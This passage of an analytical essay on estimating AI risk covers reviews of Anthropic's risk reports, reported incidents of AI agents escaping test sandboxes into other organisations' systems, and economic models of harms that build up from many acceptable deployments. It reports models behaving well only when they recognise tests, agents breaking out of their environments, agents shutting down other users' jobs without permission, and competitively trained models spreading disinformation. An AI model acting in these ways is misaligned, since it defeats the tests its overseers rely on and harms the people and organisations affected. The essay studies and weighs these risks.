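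Anthropic claims, for example, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. From each of these alone, it concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they are at least partly independent, like the barriers in a fault tree.

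A model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20 per cent chance that a model is misaligned and has a test that catches 80 per cent of misaligned models, without false alarms. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But if the test catches only 20 per cent of misaligned models, because most of them recognise it and behave well, the chance falls only to about 17 per cent.

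METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

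Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes responded for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

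These doubts matter more for future models than for the ones under review. The argument that a model is too weak to do great harm no longer applies once a stronger model is released, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the limits of its analysis. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

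METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

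Independent review cannot make up for a vague claim, either. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure the risk. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, would rather have investigators produce and publish much more evidence than certify the claims companies make now. That would also make it easier to judge the evaluators, but trade secrets are an obstacle, as the November redactions show.

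Safeguards can also fail without anybody noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes a gap that went undetected for eleven months in one of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. If an assessor had estimated the classifier's failure rate at 10 per cent during that time, the estimate would have been far too low for content that fell into the gap.

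### What incident reports add

Once a system is in use, analysts can correct their estimates using reports of accidents and near misses. These reports are particularly useful for finding causes that nobody had included in the fault tree. They are less reliable for estimating probabilities, partly because the number of reports depends on how hard people look for incidents.

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

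Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about 2 in 100,000, and four in 481 million is less than 1 in 100 million. Neither rate is the chance that an agent will break out when it has the opportunity, because most transcripts in the larger set offered no such opportunity. The first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. The four incidents were also not independent, because all of them took place in tests built by the same outside company, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

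People also disagree about which cause to count. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that the AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis of alignment, and they look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A fault tree can include both causes. These incidents required an open connection and a model willing to exploit it, so removing either would have prevented them. But closing the connection is not a workable fix when an agent needs the internet to do its job.

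A record with no accidents can be just as hard to interpret. If each grid agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a blackout in a year, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 3,000 years of combined use. The 100 utilities would need about 30 years without a blackout before they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 0.1 per cent. If the danger is a single flaw that all the agents share, running 100 of them for a year counts as only one trial, and the utilities would need about 3,000 years. Each major update to the model might restart the count. A few weeks without an accident after a release can rule out frequent disasters but provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

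One serious incident may justify action before anyone can calculate how often such incidents happen. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributed the pause to early evidence that a forthcoming model might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The incident showed that such a failure was possible, and the evidence about the new model suggested that the next one could be worse.

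These methods work best when there is an event to define, a system with clear boundaries and a cause that investigators can trace. The blackout had all three. The flash crash of 2010 had only a definable event, but investigators could still work backwards from it.

The flood of job applications in the labour market example doesn't offer even that starting point, because the harm doesn't happen on any particular day. An assessor could invent an event, such as applications per vacancy passing 100, and try to estimate its probability. But the branches of the tree would be people's decisions to buy the writing tool, and each purchase gives others a reason to buy it too. An assessor who treated those decisions as independent faults would badly underestimate the chance that nearly everyone ends up using the tool.

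Even a law that made companies report every malfunction would not bring this harm to light, because there would be nothing to report.

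## Working out how acceptable uses add up to harm

When nothing malfunctions, an analyst has to count uses instead of failures and work out how harm grows as uses increase. A small invented model illustrates this.

One hundred firms can each deploy an AI sales agent that writes to the other firms' purchasing departments. Each agent earns its owner $1 million a year. Staff lose time reading the messages, and all 100 firms share that cost equally. An agent deployed alone wastes $20,000 of staff time. Agents compete for attention, so when the number of agents doubles, each has to send twice as many messages to get noticed. If k firms deploy agents, each agent causes 0.02k million dollars of harm, and the total harm is 0.02k² million dollars.

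### Why every firm deploys

A firm compares its $1 million gain with its share of the harm it adds. The hundredth agent adds the most, raising the total from $196.02 million to $200 million, but its owner bears only a hundredth of the extra $3.98 million, or $39,800. Deploying is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it leaves a firm better off whatever the other firms do. All 100 firms deploy, and together they gain $100 million and lose $200 million, which leaves each $1 million worse off than if nobody had deployed.

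The net gain, k − 0.02k², is largest when 25 firms deploy. The twenty-fifth agent adds slightly less harm than the $1 million it earns, and the twenty-sixth adds slightly more.

| Firms deploying | Total benefit | Total harm | Net gain | Harm added by the latest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1m | $0.02m | $0.98m | $0.02m |
| 25 | $25m | $12.5m | $12.5m | $0.98m |
| 26 | $26m | $13.52m | $12.48m | $1.02m |
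| 50 | $50m | $50m | 0 | $1.98m |
| 100 | $100m | $200m | −$100m | $3.98m |

The firms would find it hard to keep an agreement that only 25 of them deploy agents. Each of the 25 would be $875,000 better off than with no agents at all, while each of the other 75 would lose $125,000 in staff time. Even those 75 would do better than if everyone deployed. But all 75 know that any one of them could gain almost $990,000 by breaking the agreement.

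### The choice of baseline

A regulator might approve any agent whose benefit exceeds its harm. If she assesses each of 100 agents as though no other firm had one, she finds $20,000 of harm and $1 million of benefit per agent, and approves them all. Each review is correct on its own terms, but together the approvals allow $200 million of harm, when the reviews found only $2 million. The other $198 million arises because the agents cause one another to send more messages, which no test of a single agent could detect.

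If she measures each agent against those already running, she approves the first 25 and refuses the twenty-sixth. This gives the best total, but it favours whoever applied first, and the twenty-sixth firm can fairly complain that its agent is identical to the others.

A regulator can also go wrong by using current conditions as the baseline. If 50 agents are already running and she allows any newcomer that raises existing harm by less than 5 per cent, the fifty-first passes, because it adds $2.02 million to $50 million, or about 4 per cent. As existing harm grows, each new agent raises it by a smaller percentage, so the hundredth passes more easily, at 2 per cent.

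The same difficulty arises when all 100 agents are running before anyone reviews them. Removing any one would prevent $3.98 million of harm and cost $1 million of benefit, so each agent fails its review. A regulator who reviewed each agent as if the other 99 would stay would ban them all and lose the $12.5 million net benefit that 25 agents could have produced. To avoid this, she has to update the count after each decision and stop after 75 withdrawals.

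Most AI tests cover one model at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up from individually acceptable uses. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) recommend supplementing these tests with oversight of companies and of how agents interact.

### Dividing the bill

Once all 100 agents are running, they cause $200 million of harm in total. Charging each firm for the harm its agent would do alone collects 100 × $20,000, or $2 million. Charging each firm for the harm the hundredth firm adds collects 100 × $3.98 million, or $398 million. Neither method collects $200 million, although both use a reasonable definition of the harm one firm caused.

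The second method collects too much because it counts most of the harm twice. Of the $3.98 million, $2 million comes from the hundredth agent's own messages and $1.98 million from the extra messages that the other 99 send in response. If every firm pays on this basis, each extra message is charged once to the firm that sends it and again to the firms that provoked it.

Charging firms in order of arrival does add up to $200 million, but the first would pay $20,000 and the last $3.98 million for identical agents. Averaging each firm's charge over every possible order of arrival gives $2 million per firm, which economists call the Shapley value. With identical firms, this is the same as an equal split. When firms differ in size or in how much they provoke others, the calculation needs data that an investigator may not have.

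Dividing the harm equally compensates the victims exactly, but it does not produce the best number of agents. If each firm paid the average harm to those harmed, firms would keep deploying until the average reached $1 million, at 50 agents, and the whole net gain would be gone. Firms would stop at 25 if each paid for the harm it added, including the effect on other agents. A court seeking compensation and a regulator setting a levy or a cap may therefore need different figures for the same conduct.

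### Changing the assumptions

**Harm with a threshold.** Suppose staff can cope with up to 60 agents at no cost, but the sixty-first makes their inboxes unusable and costs the firms $200 million. If all 100 firms deploy an agent, each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without its own. Charging for stand-alone harm would collect nothing, and so would charging for the harm added by the hundredth firm.

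The incentives change too. A firm that knows 60 agents are running will not add another, because its share of the harm would be $2 million and its gain only $1 million. Publishing the threshold might therefore be enough to make the firms stop at 60. But if all 100 agents are already running, no firm gains by withdrawing alone. Firms also have less reason to hold back when they are unsure where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to lie at any of the next 40 agents, the next firm's expected share of the harm is only $50,000, compared with its gain of $1 million.

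In the basic model, the hundredth firm can prevent $3.98 million of harm by giving up $1 million. But if other firms are waiting to enter the market and one of them replaces any firm that abstains, the abstaining firm loses its $1 million and prevents nothing. If replacement is likely but not certain, the expected benefit shrinks in proportion, and once the chance of replacement passes about 75 per cent, the expected harm prevented is less than the $1 million the firm gives up. The claim that "someone else would have done it" is therefore a matter of degree, and an investigator should ask for evidence of who was waiting and how quickly they could have started. A rule that binds only the present firms would also fail, because the waiting firms would replace them.

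**Harm in proportion to use.** If every agent caused $2 million of harm regardless of how many others there were, 100 agents would again cause $200 million. The stand-alone charge, the charge based on the hundredth firm and the equal share would all be $2 million. A regulator who assessed the first agent with no others deployed would refuse it, since it does twice as much harm as good. Each firm would still want to deploy, because it would bear only $20,000 of the harm its own agent caused. The incentive problem therefore arises because the harm is shared, and the curve in the basic model hides that problem from anyone who reviews agents one at a time.

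| How 100 agents cause $200m of harm | Harm from the first | Harm from the hundredth | Stand-alone charges collect | Hundredth-firm charges collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising with the square of the number | $0.02m | $3.98m | $2m | $398m |
| All at once, at the sixty-first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to the number | $2m | $2m | $200m | $200m |

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a case of proportional harm, in which firms replace workers who are also their customers. Its illustrative figures imply that for every $100 of wages, AI does the same task for $30 and saves the employer $70. The displaced worker earns back $30 of the lost wages elsewhere and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. With seven firms sharing that loss, the one that automated bears only $5 of it. That firm keeps automating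 until the cost of fitting AI to the next task reaches $65 ($70 minus $5), whereas the firms acting together would stop at $35 ($70 minus $35).

Their result gets worse with more competition, because each firm's share of the lost sales shrinks. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop at the right point. Similarly, in the sales-agent model, a single owner of all 100 firms would deploy 25 agents, two owners with 50 firms each would deploy a total of 50, and four owners would deploy all 100. This kind of harm can therefore occur in a market with only a few independent companies, and breaking up a large company could increase it.

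### How a better tool can make hiring worse

In the sales-agent model, each firm harms the others in an obvious way. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found a less obvious case, in which firms do worse because they all rely on the same good advice.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list that may be wrong. Its own recruiter might have spotted somebody the list undervalued.

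The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the runner-up on that list, which makes a second opinion useful. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left. If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if both used recruiters.

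The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use a recruiter, because independence is valuable. Kleinberg and Raghavan then raise the algorithm's accuracy until that firm would do equally well with either. The firm would do better with a recruiter if its rival also used one, because a recruiter is now weaker competition than the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, both firms choose it, but they are still worse off than if both used recruiters.

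An example with three candidates shows the size of the effect. The candidates' work is worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing. In the Mallows model, a standard ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Here, each such mistake divides the likelihood of a recruiter's ranking by 2 and that of the algorithm's ranking by 2.2. The recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

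| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | $124,100 | $122,700 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $128,200 | $123,900 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both buy it, and each ends up with a slightly worse hire than if neither had bought it.

The loss here is about 0.2 per cent, and it occurs only within a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm put the best candidate first less than about 59.3 per cent of the time, at least one firm would sometimes prefer its recruiter. Above about 60.5 per cent, the gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss of independence and both firms would benefit. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also modest: about 4 per cent in one, and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. They also report a ranking model in which sharing an algorithm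 makes no difference, and a case with 15 candidates where sharing one is better than using an equally accurate recruiter. Their theorem proves that the harm can happen without a fault or a shock, but not that it happens in any particular hiring market.

They left open how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that, for any number of firms and tools, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as an equilibrium, in which no firm gains by switching alone. The proof starts with the candidates whom firms would hire under the best arrangement. If, in equilibrium, the candidates already taken by earlier firms account for at least half the value of that arrangement, the equilibrium has captured that half. Otherwise, adding up what each firm could expect if it alone switched to its choice under the best arrangement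 gives at least half the value. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' total in equilibrium must be at least as large.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this bound reassuring, although a hiring market that lost half its value would be in serious trouble. The bound also requires that any two candidates are at least as likely to be ranked in the right order as in the wrong one, and that no hire has negative value. It does not apply to the sales-agent model, where a gain of $12.5 million is possible but the equilibrium is a loss of $100 million.

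Raghavan himself now thinks critics have overstated the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the theorem assumes recruiters make independent mistakes. Real recruiters share prejudices, such as overrating attractive candidates, so replacing them with one algorithm removes less variety than the theorem implies. Firms can also profit by looking for good candidates whom the common tool misses. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) similarly finds that results improve greatly when firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of just following it.

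Hedden and Raghavan also propose combining many assessments into one shared tool. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a tool that averaged all the firms' separate estimates produced the best hires. Firms using their own estimates did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than either. But somebody has to pay for all the separate estimates before a vendor can combine them, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical. A regulator worried about a common hiring tool should therefore find out how much independent information it replaces, as well as how accurate it is. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) is an early study of how shared vendors link an applicant's results across employers, but its evidence is separate from the theorem.

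### When one person's loss is another's gain

Economists object that some of the losses in such calculations are only transfers. If AI lowers the wage for a task, the employer or its customers keep the money the worker loses, so the two amounts cancel out when an analyst adds up everyone's gains and losses. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (Lienke, 2023) describes the traditional reasoning that agencies should make total benefits as large as they can, and Congress can correct unfair distribution with taxes and payments.

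Equitable Growth (2023), a US research organisation, gives an example of how this affects real decisions, a federal rule that made more workers eligible for overtime pay. Because the extra wages came from employers, officials did not count them as a benefit. Early in 2025, President Trump directed his budget office to withdraw the 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which had given agencies more room to consider who gains and who loses. The order (Federal Register, 2025) restored the 2003 guidance.

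The objection is partly right about the labour market in which applicants buy AI writing tools. The first buyer's extra interviews came from other applicants, so they were a transfer. The fees go to the vendor, so they are a loss to society only to the extent that running the tool uses resources. But the hours that employers spend reading 90,000 extra applications are a loss, because nobody receives them.

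In the sales-agent model all the harm is wasted staff time, so the objection does not apply. It would matter if three quarters of the harm were lower prices that the firms had to accept, because their customers would gain that money. Only $50 million of the $200 million would then be a net loss. The hundredth agent would add $995,000 to the net loss and earn $1 million, so the best number of agents would be 100 instead of 25. The firms would still be $100 million worse off between them and could make the same complaint.

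Before leaving out a loss as "only a transfer", an analyst must check where the matching gain is counted. Suppose $400,000 of a firm's $1 million gain comes from paying lower wages. Leaving out the workers' loss would still count the employer's gain. The analyst should either include both the gain and the loss or remove both.

A transfer can also cause a real loss because of its timing. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, model workers who lose income when their occupation is automated, then slowly move to other jobs and recover. These workers would like to borrow against their later income but cannot, so a dollar in the first years is worth more to them than a dollar later. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. In a version fitted to US data, Beraja and Zorzi find that the best policy lengthens the half-life of automation, roughly the time it takes to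 get halfway, from 16 years to 22. The government does this with a tax that starts at about 5 per cent, peaks at about 7 and disappears by year 25.

The policy raises the welfare of workers in automated occupations by the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations 0.08 per cent, while overall welfare rises by 0.20 per cent. Beraja and Zorzi weight people's welfare so that the result does not depend on a preference for equality. Their argument does, however, depend on the government being unable to relieve the workers' shortage of cash directly. They estimate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average affected worker to help as much as the tax, and that the total cost would far exceed what the United States now budgets for such help.

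Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer the objection differently. In their model, excessive automation leaves both workers and owners worse off, so it cannot be a transfer from one to the other, though it could be partly a transfer to customers. In the basic version, firms produce as much as before and prices fall when displaced workers spend less, so the remaining buyers pay less for the same goods. The model's total includes profits and wages but not that saving, so the claim of a pure loss is weaker than it appears. The conclusion also reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, since firms would then automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

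Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has a similar gap, because it considers only the quality of employers' hires. Hedden and Raghavan note that when all firms make offers at once from the same ranking, a candidate who gets one offer gets them all. These candidates can then choose their favourite employer and perhaps bargain for higher pay, so part of the employers' loss may be a gain for workers.

For each loss, an analyst should record who, if anyone, receives the matching gain. Losses without a matching gain help to determine how many deployments are too many. Transfers raise a question of fairness, which taxes and benefits can address without limiting the technology, provided that somebody actually makes the payments. Guessing what share of the harm is a transfer is risky because the best number of deployments can depend on it. In the sales-agent model, the best number of agents is 25 if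 none of the harm is a transfer, 50 if half is, and 100 if three quarters is.

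## Evidence that accumulated harms occur

The model of 100 sales agents shows that acceptable uses can add up to harm. To find out whether they do, researchers have to observe real markets or run experiments, and the usual kind of experiment can give the wrong answer.

### Why an ordinary trial misses the harm

Suppose researchers run an ordinary randomised trial in the invented labour market, where 1,000 people compete for 200 interviews. They give the AI writing tool to 500 applicants picked at random, who then send 100 applications each. The other 500, the control group, still send ten. On average, users get 0.36 interviews each and non-users get 0.04. The researchers would conclude that the tool is worth an extra 0.33 interviews per person, but if everyone had it, the gain would be zero.

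Before the trial, everyone could expect 0.2 interviews. Users gained 0.16 and non-users lost 0.16, so half of the measured benefit comes from harm to the control group. Harm that falls on everyone equally is even harder to detect. In the 100-firm model, firms with and without agents lose the same amount of staff time, so comparing them doesn't reveal the loss.

Trials of this kind rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that one person's result not depend on whether other people get the treatment. When this assumption fails, researchers can compare whole markets, for instance by giving the tool to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. This makes the sample much smaller. If 10,000 applicants live in 20 towns, the researchers have only 20 units to compare, and those units are independent only if few people apply for jobs in neighboring towns.

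Another method is to find out what people would want if everyone else changed too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had real money at stake. By the standard measure of a product's value, which assumes that other people's use stays the same, both platforms made the students better off. Counting the effects on non-users turned the result negative. Some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

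### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Economists can compare whole markets of German petrol stations without running an experiment. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the government in real time. Pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price records to study the software's effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

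No public record lists the stations that bought the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary with the same title as the paper. They looked for sudden changes in four behaviours: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

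Adopters might have had higher margins anyway, for example because they had better managers. To account for this, the economists predicted whether each station had adopted the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. When a head office helps its stations buy software, that help doesn't depend on who manages each station.

Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station adopted, to almost 40 per cent above those in markets where none did. A trial at one station in each town would therefore have missed the effect.

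Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects rivals to match its cuts at once has little to gain from cutting. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the programs, which suggests that the programs took time to learn this. They estimated the eventual increase at 3.2 cents a litre, or 1.60 euros on a 50-litre tank.

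The direction of the result is more certain than its size. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors estimated an average effect of 9 per cent, and 28 per cent in two-station markets. The 2021 draft raised the second figure to 38 per cent. It also used a different set of habits to identify adopters, and so counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters. The method would also give misleading results if brands that promoted the software changed something else at the same time, such as their general pricing policy. No one outside the industry knows whether competing stations bought the same program or different ones. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out, because the two cases call for different remedies.

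### Cover letters and the loss of a signal

The AI writing tool in the invented labour market has a real counterpart. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024 on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term work. They had a language model score application letters from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one addressed the job.

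Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued letters that matched the job well. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between letters, helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less. By 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase was worth about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each extra point fell by a larger proportion, from about $9 to $3.

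Employers had good reason to trust the letters less. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a letter usually matched it better to the job, and their effort predicted whether they would finish the job successfully. When applicants used the website's own AI tool, they tended to spend less time on the higher-scoring letters.

To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed cover letters from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers came out slightly ahead because cheaper labour made up for weaker hires, and the combined loss to workers and employers was only about 1 per cent. These results are simulated, not observed. The model leaves out AI's other effects, such as making weak programmers better, and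 assumes that employers get no new signal to replace the letter.

In the real data, the number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, an increase similar to the flood in the invented market. Most of the increase came from having more applicants and fewer jobs in the sample. The number of workers applying grew by 46 per cent and the number of jobs fell by 17 per cent, while the average worker sent only 23 per cent more applications. AI may have drawn in some of those workers, but we cannot tell from these counts how many.

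*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million applications on the same website during 2023. That April, the site gave its AI writing tool to workers on certain paid plans. Those with access wrote better-matched letters and received perhaps 5 per cent more callbacks, though the callback result is fragile. Evaluators using conventional methods could have stopped there and judged the tool a success.

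Cui and colleagues also found that, across the whole market, the callback advantage of a better-matched letter fell by 52 per cent after the launch. It fell by 36 per cent even for letters written without the tool. Employers could not see who had used it, so they seem to have discounted everybody's letters, including those from the control group. GPT-4 may have caused some of the decline, since OpenAI had released it a month earlier and applicants could have used it undetected.

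Employers adapted quickly, and the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22 per cent stronger. Wages and the shares of jobs filled and completed did not noticeably change. The shift probably hurt newcomers, who had no reviews. Cui and colleagues warn that employers of first-time job seekers, or colleges choosing students, may have less other information about applicants to rely on.

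Both studies use the same website, so they do not confirm each other independently. *Labor market signals* (2026) offers separate evidence. Language models improved applicants' letters, especially the weaker ones, but the applicants did not get more interviews. Recruiters who learned about AI use placed more value on good letters written by people. The loss of information is not inevitable, though. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview about his research, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI blurs the differences between applicants under some conditions and sharpens them under others. On Freelancer.com it helped the weakest writers most, which narrows the differences.

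### Experiments on AI models

Researchers have much more control over AI models in a laboratory than over employers or petrol stations, though the results may not carry over to real use. They can test, for example, how often different models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

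A company that uses a second model to check the first would therefore miss the error in 60 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. Buying the second model from another supplier may not help much, because larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. However, the figure comes from test questions, where misleading wording or a mistake in the answer key can also lead two models to the same wrong answer, and it does not give the chance that 100 power-grid agents would fail on the same day.

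In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

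Other language models played the audience in the experiment, and real customers, particularly repeat buyers, might punish lies more severely. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' approval might also end up with a less honest model. The experiment therefore supports a structural explanation only if competition pushes companies to train on customers' approval.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that share something scarce. It compared one agent acting for all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. In one setting, agents ran jobs for researchers who shared an overnight computing budget. In another, software developers needed to get their fixes in before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows how close two of Anthropic's models came to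 the best possible result.

| | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders and made bookings. The single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

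The computing budget comes closest to a structural hazard. Each agent reasonably aimed to finish its own user's jobs, but none took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most, and teams wasted budget on work they never finished. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a good total score could hide unfair treatment of individual users.

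Other failures were more ordinary. The assistant placing a group order often checked out before reading everyone's requests. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed Opus 5 runs with checkout blocked until the assistant had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they repeated them unchanged. A platform could make that change on its own. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95 per cent, higher than the single agent's.

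The researchers designed the simulated scenarios to create conflict, and a single agent that knows everyone's wishes is a demanding standard. Real users may not want to share their wishes with it. The experiment still shows that how people divide work among agents can affect the outcome even when the models and tasks stay the same.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of grouping more precisely. Each group had nine agents and could complete up to eight jobs. Every agent's prompt contained a number. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one, but across the experiment the two conditions used exactly the same prompts. With one model, Sol, groups completed 5.1 jobs on average when their numbers matched and 7.25 when they differed.

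Individual behaviour hardly changed. Sol's agents requested the option labelled A 160 times out of 216 in the first condition and 158 times in the second. The groups did better because their members' choices complemented each other. The result depends on the model, since Gemini also improved but Haiku's agents chose A every time.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The cause of a harm is much harder to find when the harm spreads across an entire economy. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than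 layoffs, and the report named AI as a possible cause.

The fall of 700,000 is a measured change, but the figure of 1.5 million also assumes that growth would have continued at its earlier pace. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could also explain the lack of hiring.

Economists could compare occupations that AI can easily do with occupations that it cannot, but AI would again affect the control group. If graduates who can't find office work apply for jobs in shops and care homes, they make it harder for others to find work there, and the comparison would understate the harm. It could also overstate the harm if companies that save money with AI hire more people for occupations in the second group. The report is a good reason to investigate AI's part in the shortfall, but it does not show how many of the missing jobs are due to AI.

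### From single markets to whole societies

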